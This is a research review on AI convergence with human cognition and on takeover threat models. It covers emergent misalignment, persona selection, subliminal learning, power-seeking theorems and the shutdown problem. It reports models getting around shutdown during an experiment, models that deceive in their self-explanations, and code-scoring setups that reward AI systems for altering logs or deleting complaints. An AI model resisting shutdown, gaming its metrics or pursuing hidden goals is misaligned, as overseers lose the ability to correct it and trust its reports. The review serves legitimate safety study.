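The correction may have gone too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. In one family of models, the correction turned a strong tendency for similarity to rise with size (0.68) into a strong tendency for it to fall (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction, and they regard convergence in overall structure as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. It looks for shared structure in the tree of shortest links that joins all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models share in such trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this shared structure mostly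 repeats the finding about neighbours.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, recorded activity from electrodes in the brains of ten epilepsy patients while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They tried to predict that activity from the numbers inside language models that had processed the same words. Predictions from larger models were more accurate, though the improvement levelled off at around 7 billion weights. The newest models tested were from the Llama 2 generation, so the study can't show how brain-like the systems of late 2026 are. Raugel, d'Ascoli and Rapin (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, found that the order of processing also matches, in that a model's early layers resemble early brain responses and its deeper layers resemble later ones.

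If that match in order reflected a shared method, different layers should correspond to different regions of the brain. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tested this with brain scans of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. The models predicted brain activity in all three languages, but the pattern of brain activity they predicted hardly changed from layer to layer. Representations that took account of the surrounding sentence did not consistently predict it better than a fixed list of numbers for each word. Yang and colleagues conclude that models and brains share stable information about meaning, which is a much weaker similarity than processing it in the same way. Vision research suggests that the shared part may be small. Chen and Bonner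 (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the most brain-like features of image networks are those that very different networks all learn, and that fewer than ten of them account for most of a network's resemblance to the brain.

### Methods of computation

Two systems can represent a problem in the same way but solve it differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

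The model had learned to add by being trained to predict text, and it had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, so its explanation did not have to match its method. People also give wrong accounts of how they reached a judgement, so the mismatch is not in itself alien. But it makes a model's description of its own reasoning poor evidence of what the model did, however human the description sounds.

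Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple test could first tell, better than chance, whether the model would get the answer right. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same structure, the models scored 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. If the models produce answers in such different ways, they can't all be using a single human method.

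The early similarity may mean little, because in one comparison untrained models scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the resemblance therefore comes from how engineers build these networks, not from what the networks learn.

### Strengths and failures

An AI can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google researchers, measures this mismatch with 544 questions meant to be easy for people. In one, the test-taker sees some coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote questions that at least one leading model had answered wrong, gave each to four people with pen and paper, and kept only those that at least three of them solved. Each question they kept has three close variants.

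The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also asked how often a model would get a question and all its variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, did best with 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% on a single try to 73.7%.

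Errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped little with pictures, though it helped a great deal with symbols. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

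These results don't show that people are more reliable, because individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to answer 16 times. Stronger evidence that models are unlike people is that different things are hard for each. Across 19 kinds of question, the kinds that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to make models fail, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

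The failures are also oddly specific. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others, yet different companies' models often failed the same version. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. A few mistakes look more human. In 8% of wrong answers, a model had overlooked the actual wording and solved the well-known form of a riddle or accepted a false premise. People did this too. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

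A model that fails a child's task may still be dangerous. Success at a hard task also doesn't show that a model could carry out a long plan without a silly mistake, because that depends on how errors build up over the course of the plan.

### Motives and the characters in human writing

Marks and colleagues use what they call the persona selection model to explain where an assistant's apparent motives come from. In pre-training, a language model learns to imitate a huge number of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots from science fiction. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the language model is like an author and the Assistant is a character, so we can predict what the system will do by asking what that character would do.

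In one test, researchers started a Claude model's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Nothing in its training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are the standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Researchers can also make the Assistant behave in a sycophantic or secretive way by strengthening the internal features that are active when the model reads about a person like that.

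If the theory is right, dangerous behaviour should come from recognizable traits, such as megalomania, paranoia or resentment, and developers would know roughly what to look for inside a model. On the opposing view, the model is like a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant character as a mask. It would have alien goals of its own and play the character only while that served them.

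Marks and colleagues aren't sure which is closer to the truth, and one of their experiments is consistent with both. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user says that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks to set. Heads meant a probability exercise, which the model prefers, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such tests, the version with only pre-training typically gave each side about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected what the model wrote as the user. Perhaps the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, or perhaps the preferences belong to the model itself.

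### A villain or an alien mechanism

The most studied case of strange motives is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on a narrow set of 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's notice of the work, the new model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Some of its answers suggested that AI should enslave humans.

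The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20% comes from eight questions the researchers selected, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed beforehand. The comparison groups matter more. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

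Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment in four families of models. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code, but was about 94 after training on secure code. Other teams have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes in art and music. The effect varies between models, however. In the 14-billion-weight model that Nadaf studied, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The comparison that first made the effect look like a response to bad intentions therefore did not hold in that model.

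This can look completely alien, because a programmer who picks up careless habits does not start to praise dictators. It is also unsettling that a small change to a model's weights can alter its behavior on every subject. But it can also look familiar, because someone who secretly puts security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, and a malicious person would give bad advice on other subjects too. In the persona account, training on such code is evidence that the Assistant is malicious, while training on insecure code written for a security course is not.

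Several experiments support the villain reading. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens internal features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening single features directly made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nadaf located a persona-related part of a model's internal activity before any harmful training. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, and adding it to the untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4%. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit it was being trained on, so it may have interfered with learning more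 generally.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a model trained on harmful examples switches to an evil character. They measured how close each of 822 test questions lay to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more evil the answer tended to be after training (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misalignment was uneven and partly predictable from the model's activity before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The effect shrank by about half on average, though an evil character should be just as evil in either format.

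They add that a model simply told to play an evil character shows no such link with distance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instruction applies to every question and involves no training examples for a question to be close to.

Costa and Vicente suggest that training on insecure code also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality in the roles of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating available 73% of the time, up from 19%, and its answers in the same role became less stable. Training on secure code had both effects, but more mildly, so fine-tuning of any kind causes part of the damage.

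Changing the intention that the examples imply, while keeping the code the same, would help to separate the readings. If the villain reading is right, the misconduct should depend on that intention, as it did in the original experiment but not in Nadaf's model. A more decisive test would be to remove stories of villains and rogue AI from the pre-training text and then repeat the fine-tuning. If the model still became broadly malicious in the same style, the stories could not be the source. Marks and colleagues cite work in which *adding* descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, which shows that such text matters but not that emergent misalignment requires it. Misconduct in forms that no human or fictional character displays would also count against the villain reading.

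The villain reading explains what the misaligned models say, and closeness to the training examples better explains where they say it.

In another result from 2025, models acquired traits in a way that has no obvious human counterpart. Cloud, Le and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of answers, up from 12%. Misalignment passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, so the signal seems to depend on details of the weights they share rather than on any meaning a reader could find in the numbers. Developers who screen training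 data by reading it would therefore not detect the transfer.

### Whether reinforcement learning is changing this

The persona account depends on pre-training, but developers now put much more effort than before into reinforcement learning, which rewards results whether or not a human would have reached them that way. Such training can produce skill that does not come from human characters. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random weights and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games.

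Language models are different because they can already imitate people when reinforcement learning begins, and training can probably adapt that ability more easily than it can build a new one. It is unclear how much later training adds. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, models struggled to learn forms of encryption that were rare in their pre-training text, which suggests that later training mostly draws out abilities the models already have. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

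Marks and colleagues did not find that thinking of the Assistant as a character became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. But they call this an intuition, and they expect that much more training could give a model aims that belong to no character. A better test would be to take copies of one model from different stages of a long reinforcement learning run and check how well a description of the Assistant's character predicts each copy's behaviour. If the predictions got steadily worse, the training would be moving the model away from human patterns.

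Such a change might not be obvious from talking to the model. If a developer rewards a model for keeping users in conversation, the model might learn to switch to whichever character seems likely to hold the current user's attention. Each character would seem human and none would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would behave as though it wanted to. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to seek reward for its own sake, which few characters in human writing do.

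The persona account is probably least reliable when an AI's work is least like a conversation. Marks and colleagues give the example of an AI that directly runs the equipment in hundreds of factories, a job that no character in human writing has.

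## Why long-term planning is held to be necessary

Some researchers think most of the danger from advanced AI comes from systems that plan far ahead. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to uncover this in a sufficiently capable agent. They want to ban building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The usual reasoning is that an AI would have to gain power over people before it could end humanity, and that gaining and using this power takes time, so an AI that cares only about the next few minutes would have no reason to try.

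### What an AI needs in order to seek power

Carlsmith gives one of the most careful versions of this reasoning and divides the conditions into agency, motivation and incentives.

Agency has four requirements. The AI must be able to search over plans, choose one and carry it out. Its behaviour must come from that planning. It must stick to the plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon gives up. It must also consider plans for gaining power. An AI might overlook such a plan even though it would have liked it, as a man with no conscience might never think of robbing his elderly neighbour. Carlsmith thinks relying on this would be worrying, because people would be safe only as long as a superintelligence kept overlooking plans it would have liked.

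To be motivated to seek power, an AI must care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and that outcome must lie far enough ahead for the AI to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might do better with more computing power, but it may not have time to hack into anyone else's machines. How far ahead an AI's goals must reach therefore depends on how fast it can gain power and use it. Carlsmith expects most attempts to gain a lot of power to take a fair amount of patience, and usually has in mind agents whose goals reach more than a month ahead.

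Even then, seeking power has to be the AI's best option by its own standards. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she would want the money if she had to live abroad under a false name, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Developers can try to change similar factors for an AI, for instance by making success less likely or by training it to mind breaking rules.

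Older arguments for AI risk mostly avoided such questions by assuming an AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. That AI would have little reason to fear failure, and if it refused to lie, it could choose a way that required no lying. Even a small use for the world would be enough reason to take over. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would be this powerful, but not obvious, because by then people could use other advanced AIs to guard against it. A weaker AI would have to weigh its chances of success, and the argument that it would seek power is much more complicated.

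Carlsmith offers these conditions for the central case of power-seeking, not for every catastrophe. Training might make an AI want power for its own sake, so it would need no further aim. An AI might also seek power irrationally. The conditions do not apply to a disaster in which no AI seeks power.

Companies want AIs that can run an experiment or complete a week-long coding project, so Carlsmith expects them to build systems that meet most of the agency and motivation conditions. Their time horizon is less certain, since many useful tasks are short and hardly anyone needs an AI that tries to make as much money as possible for the rest of time. But people may well want one that helps a company grow over the next five years or looks after their retirement savings.

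### How far ahead is far enough

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates where the horizon condition comes from. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward a day for doing its job and cares only about the next *H* days. If it just does its job, it earns *H* units in total.

It could instead spend *k* days seeking power, during which it earns nothing. With probability *p* it succeeds and earns *R* a day for the remaining *H* − *k* days. If it fails, it gets nothing. On average it earns *pR*(*H* − *k*), so seeking power pays when

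*pR*(*H* − *k*) > *H*.

If *pR* is greater than 1, this is the same as *H* > *k* × *pR*/(*pR* − 1). If *pR* is 1 or less, seeking power is never worthwhile, however patient the agent is.

| Chance of success (*p*) | Daily reward with power (*R*) | Days needed to gain power (*k*) | Horizon above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 37.5 days |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 1.25 days |
| 0.2 | 10 | 30 | 60 days |
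| 0.5 | 2 | any | it never pays |

*H* must be greater than *k* however large the reward, because power that comes after the agent has stopped caring is worth nothing to it. The model makes a long horizon necessary in this sense, but "long" only means longer than the time it takes to gain power. An AI that could gain power in a day would meet the condition if it cared about the day after tomorrow, and few people would call that long-term planning.

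In the model, incentives also matter as much as patience. If the agent dislikes breaking rules as much as losing 100 days' reward, then with *p* = 0.5, *R* = 10 and *k* = 1, it needs a horizon of more than 26.25 days instead of 1.25. If good security cuts the chance of success to 0.1, then *pR* is 1 and the bid is never worthwhile, however long the horizon.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

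Mathematical work on power-seeking usually replaces the fixed cut-off with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its full value, so when γ is 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth. An agent optimizes only for the next step if γ is 0, and for its long-run average reward if γ is 1.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies idealized agents that move between a finite number of states, collect a reward in each, and always act optimally. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible sets of rewards. A switched-off agent can never leave that state, so the state has very little power. They prove that in many such worlds, most sets of rewards make it best to avoid being switched off.

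The proof works by swapping rewards between states. If a very patient agent must settle permanently in one of 1,000 states, and being switched off is one of them, it will choose the state with the highest reward. If we shuffle the rewards at random, the switched-off state gets the highest reward only one time in 1,000. Similarly, in the game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other states. Most sets of rewards therefore favour staying alive, even if they look nothing like the game's real scoring.

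The results depend heavily on how patient the agent is. One theorem holds for every discount rate, but only in worlds where one set of options contains an exact copy of the other, a kind of symmetry that Turner and colleagues call "hard-to-satisfy". The broader result, which covers Pac-Man, is for agents with γ = 1. Turner and colleagues show that an action that gains power at γ = 1 also gains it at values close enough to 1, but they leave open whether it is still the best action at those values. It is only a conjecture that patient agents would pile up resources at the expense of others. In one of their examples, an agent with γ = 0 is as likely to move toward the smaller set of options as toward the larger one, because it considers only the next state.

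These theorems measure time in steps, and a step could be a year or a thousandth of a second. Like the simple model, they link power-seeking to how far ahead an agent looks relative to how fast it can act, not to any particular number of years.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Turner's doctoral thesis (2022) and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the results to many agents that do not always act optimally. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops discounting and lets an agent rank final outcomes in any way. It finds some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals, but shows that in many situations it is impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

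Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that under certain conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to keep its off switch from being pressed, or to get it pressed if it prefers that. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 each day and learns that its operators will switch it off before it receives tomorrow's. If its daily discount factor γ is 0.5, all its future rewards are worth 1 to it today, so it would give up at most one day's reward to stay on. If γ is 0.99, they are worth 99. This is a problem for developers, because they want patient agents for long projects.

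### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, does not dispute the proofs by Turner and colleagues but denies that they support fears of an existential catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if it were possible to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that an AI would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to gain power, not just that it would find power useful.

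The theorems do not show this. They are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and an agent that wants to save whales has a reason to stay switched on even if it is no threat to anyone. They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which could include helping people.

Thorstad then argues that the same counting leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose we add a "Dreamland" to the agent's world, a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most sets of rewards favour going there, so we could make AIs safe by telling them about it. Someone might reply that a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same. But then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent will want, and the argument about shutdown also loses its support.

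The theorems, like the count of possible minds, leave out how training shapes an AI's values. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her would prefer to rob her if we swapped how much they value each act, but that does not mean they nearly became a robber.

This seems right as a criticism of what people infer from the theorems, but it gives little reason to expect training to go well. Thorstad suggests that capable AIs will learn enough morality to avoid the worst outcomes, and reports that when GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer, its answer was that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up its research. But a model's description of its own behaviour can be wrong, as was a Claude model's account of how it added 36 and 59, and a system can know what people value without sharing those values.

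Thornley's result also depends on the assumption that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the off switch, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether agents must simply act on what they would otherwise prefer. Thorstad's dog would like to eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. Perhaps an AI could similarly prefer to stay on and still shut down on request, but nobody has shown that training can make a very capable AI do this reliably.

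Some models have already resisted shutdown, and they apparently needed no longer-term aim than finishing a list of maths problems. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models such a list and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind explained more clearly how to shut down, the three models it tested stopped resisting entirely. Much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions, and none of the models was in a position to do serious harm.

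### Short-term AI against long-term AI

An AI with long-term goals might fail if it tried to take over. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. But they doubt that such an AI would beat people who have powerful AIs of their own.

In this argument, a goal is long-term if it takes planning on a scale similar to taking over the world, over a long time and among many people or other agents. The definition combines the planning ability a goal requires with how far ahead the goal lies. Raising a country's output over the next generation is a long-term goal. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and choosing the best shares for next week are short-term goals, because people can judge the results on their own merits. An AI with only short-term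 goals can still act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares.

Barak and Edelman argue that two hypotheses must both be true for people to lose control. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that in several key fields, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They think the second is needed because the rogue AI would face future people, who unlike people today would have short-term AIs to write secure software, look for suspicious behaviour and design new technology.

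Barak and Edelman imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the human chief executive can understand and check. An AI chief executive would instead be useful for a strategy so intricate that nobody could explain why it should work, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only once every reply has been considered. The board would have to trust the strategy blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

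Six claims support their doubts about the second hypothesis:

1. Greater intelligence helps less the further ahead one looks. Advanced models forecast the weather much better than simple ones over a few days, but lose their advantage over longer periods.
2. Engineers may be able to take powerful short-term parts out of a long-term system. Ideas from AlphaZero, which learned chess by reinforcement learning, went into Stockfish, a chess program that does not learn that way and now beats programs that do.
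3. Data and computing power may set firm limits on what an AI can do, so it could not improve itself forever just by rewriting its code.
4. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer.
5. Some powerful AIs will therefore learn from short-term objectives, such as predicting the next piece of text, and will learn most of their skills in training and not on the job. By the essay's own figures, a trillion pieces of text are what a worker would read in about 500,000 years (it says 5 million, apparently by mistake).
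6. Short-term training will not reliably produce a long-term goal unless that goal is connected with doing well in training.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this last claim with a text-predicting model that writes "blah" over and over. The first few are bad predictions, but after ten or so the next "blah" is very easy to predict, so a model optimizing its total score might write "blah" despite the early losses. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training scored each prediction separately and on text written by people.

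*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* concludes that short-term AIs "cannot by design have any long-term goals", including killing everyone. It concedes in a footnote that training meant to produce only short-term goals might accidentally produce long-term ones, but says this should be easier to avoid than giving a long-term AI the right goals. In the comments, Edelman also granted that taking short-term parts out of a long-term system would probably be extremely hard, which considerably weakens the second claim.

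### Whether the humans would win

An AI that plans long-term may be a threat even without the insurmountable advantage that Barak and Edelman argue it would lack. In the simple model, a one-in-five chance of success was enough to make a bid for power worthwhile, and people would have to defeat every attempt. People would also need AIs they could trust. Barak and Edelman say that loss of control requires every powerful system to develop long-term goals, but if only one in ten did and nobody could tell which, people might rely on the wrong one.

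Barak and Edelman's evidence about leadership is thin. It comes from tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if quick information-processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

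But firms also choose leaders for their experience, contacts and confidence, and few people with all of these will score in the top 0.1% on a test. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay their leaders so much that they would probably hire cleverer ones if it helped. Yet in the same table, scores rise with firm size, from 0.4 above average for chief executives of the smallest firms to 0.6 for those of medium-sized firms and 0.85 for those of the largest. And differences between people are weak evidence about a system that can read every document in a company and run as thousands of copies.

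Barak and Edelman's division of jobs into long-term and short-term is also doubtful. A reader of their essay objected that scientists often follow very long research programmes, such as the one that led to a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it long before anyone knew it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof. The reader added that many chief executives worry mostly about the next quarter.

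Chaos limits strategy because a surprise election or a stock market crash can upset a detailed ten-year takeover plan in its second year. But a planner can change course as events unfold, and some things, such as money and spare computers, are useful whatever happens. A small short-term advantage can also compound. If two firms start at the same size and one grows 1% a month faster, it will be about 3.3 times as large as the other after ten years, even if it never plans more than a month ahead. If the slower firm had equally good AIs, it might keep up, as Barak and Edelman expect. But since such growth doesn't require a long-term plan, chaos is a poor reason to think that only a long-term planner could gain a great deal of power.

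The claim about training is easier to check with arithmetic. Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, and the AI gets a reward only if it finishes the task. About 37% of attempts would get through 100 steps (0.99<sup>100</sup>), but only about 0.004% would get through 1,000 (0.99<sup>1,000</sup>). The AI would complete the longer task about once in 23,000 attempts and learn almost nothing from the failures.

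However, the 1% can be lowered. If a better model has a 0.1% chance of a dead end at each step, 37% of its attempts survive 1,000 steps, about the same share as the weaker model managed over 100. A model that has already learned from human writing starts out with far fewer dead ends than one that acts at random, and an AI that can notice and undo its mistakes will also have fewer. Developers can reward progress along the way. They can also restore an earlier state in software and let the model try again, which they can't do in most of the world.

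When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had seen little success outside games and other simple settings, and they said the most exciting advances had come from other methods. That is now out of date, as OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train its o1 and o3 models to reason at length before answering. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio says these models mark a jump in ability that he and others had thought was many years away. He adds that companies have a huge commercial incentive to build AI that can plan over longer periods, because it needs that ability to replace people in some jobs. AI agents have since completed longer and longer tasks.

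Much of this success has come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly. Barak and Edelman's claim may still hold for a task such as running a country for 20 years, because nobody can let an AI try that thousands of times and reward the best attempts. An AI might learn to plan on shorter tasks and apply the skill to longer ones, but how well this works is an empirical question. If it works badly, the most powerful AIs will be short-term ones. Barak and Edelman would find that reassuring. But Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on their essay that they had overlooked other ways powerful AIs could turn against people, even if nobody wanted an AI for its long-term planning.

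## How systems with short-term aims could still take control

An AI built only for short tasks might acquire long-term aims anyway, as it becomes more capable or as its developers correct its mistakes. A takeover could then still require long-term aims, but developers couldn't prevent those aims by setting only short tasks. Alternatively, the AI might keep its short-term aims and take control, because it can do so before its current task ends or because many such systems undermine human control at once. If that is possible, a takeover doesn't require long-term aims.

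### Ability and wanting

In 2023 some people argued that chatbots didn't seem to want anything, so the old fears about AI agents looked mistaken. Nate Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the same systems also failed at long tasks, such as a large, novel engineering project or a book series with a lot of foreshadowing. He called the apparent lack of wants and the failure at long tasks "more-or-less the same fact" and expected them to change together.

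"Want" and "goal" refer only to behaviour here. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would be reasonable to start talking about its goals.

Long projects run into unexpected problems, such as a supplier going bankrupt halfway through building a bridge. To finish the bridge anyway, a system must keep returning to that target instead of switching to another. Soares adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants, but people invented birth control. A system that is very good at getting around obstacles might then treat a person who tries to switch it off as another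 obstacle.

MIRI's *The Problem* calls long-horizon problem-solving "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". As evidence, it cites OpenAI's o1, which planned further ahead than earlier models and also acted more tenaciously. It also cites the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plan as soon as it is blocked. But Stockfish's goal ends at checkmate, so even a very persistent system can have only a short-term goal.

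Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on Soares's post. An AI that is good at working out which action would get the most of X may be just as good at doing this for Y if someone asks about Y instead. An AI travel agent could find one customer a way to Rome despite cancelled trains, then find the next customer a way to Oslo, with no lingering interest in Rome. People can change what this system pursues by changing the prompt, whereas arguments for AI risk depend on an AI whose aims people can't control or test. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it failed to distinguish between these two kinds of wanting.

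Another commenter replied that a system wanting only what its prompt asked for would be very safe, but would still want things. The commenter thought people should first agree that capable systems will want things, and then argue about whether they will be able to see and control what future systems want. The commenter placed their hopes in AIs that write out their reasoning honestly, and was studying what happens when an AI learns to use euphemisms for its plans.

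This narrows the disagreement, but it makes Soares's claim less informative about danger. Christiano's reply also fits current AI less well than when he wrote it, because developers now rely much more heavily on reinforcement learning. A commenter who took his side granted that people might lose control over what agents pursue if most of the agents' power came from reinforcement learning, rather than from imitating people or from the software people build around a model.

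They also argued about whether a long project needs any one person or system to aim for the final result. Soares has pointed out elsewhere that nobody can ask an AI for a complete plan in advance, because a plan that covered every possible surprise would be far too big. Even a chess program has to look at the board again after each move. But someone could ask the AI for a good next action each time something happens. Companies finish ten-year projects even though many of their employees care mainly about doing this week's work well, and a set of AI systems might do the same.

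One commenter proposed settling the matter with a prediction, giving a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookstore. If so, the commenter was 85% confident that an AI no more agent-like than GPT-4 could do it. Others pointed out that nobody could measure how agent-like a system was, which was what they disagreed about.

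Even if the ability to complete long projects does bring wants with it, an AI with that ability isn't necessarily dangerous. According to a later review of Soares's post, an AI could want to finish a long project and also want to act with integrity, and the second want could win whenever the two conflict, as it often does in people. Or developers might build the first want so that it never makes betrayal attractive. They could also keep people in the loop and decline to build AIs that complete long projects on their own, though they would give up a lot of money.

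### How corrections can lengthen the horizon

In a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, Christiano described how a business that only wanted good code could end up with an AI with long-term goals. The AI in his example has learned a great deal about programming, servers and users from quick feedback, but it may be worse than a person at long-term planning.

The business can train the AI in two ways. It can have someone read the code, ask the AI to explain its decisions and score the work without running it. Or it can run the code, measure how much computing power it uses and see what users say in the first hour. Running code is a very useful way to judge it, especially if the engineer who wrote it knows more than the judge, so the business will often choose to score outcomes.

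Scoring code by its outcomes rewards good code, but also any code that makes the measurements look good. A program could alter its own logs, delete complaints or trick users into leaving positive reviews. If the AI discovers such tricks, training will reinforce them. The AI still has a short goal horizon at this stage, because it aims only to make the first hour look good.

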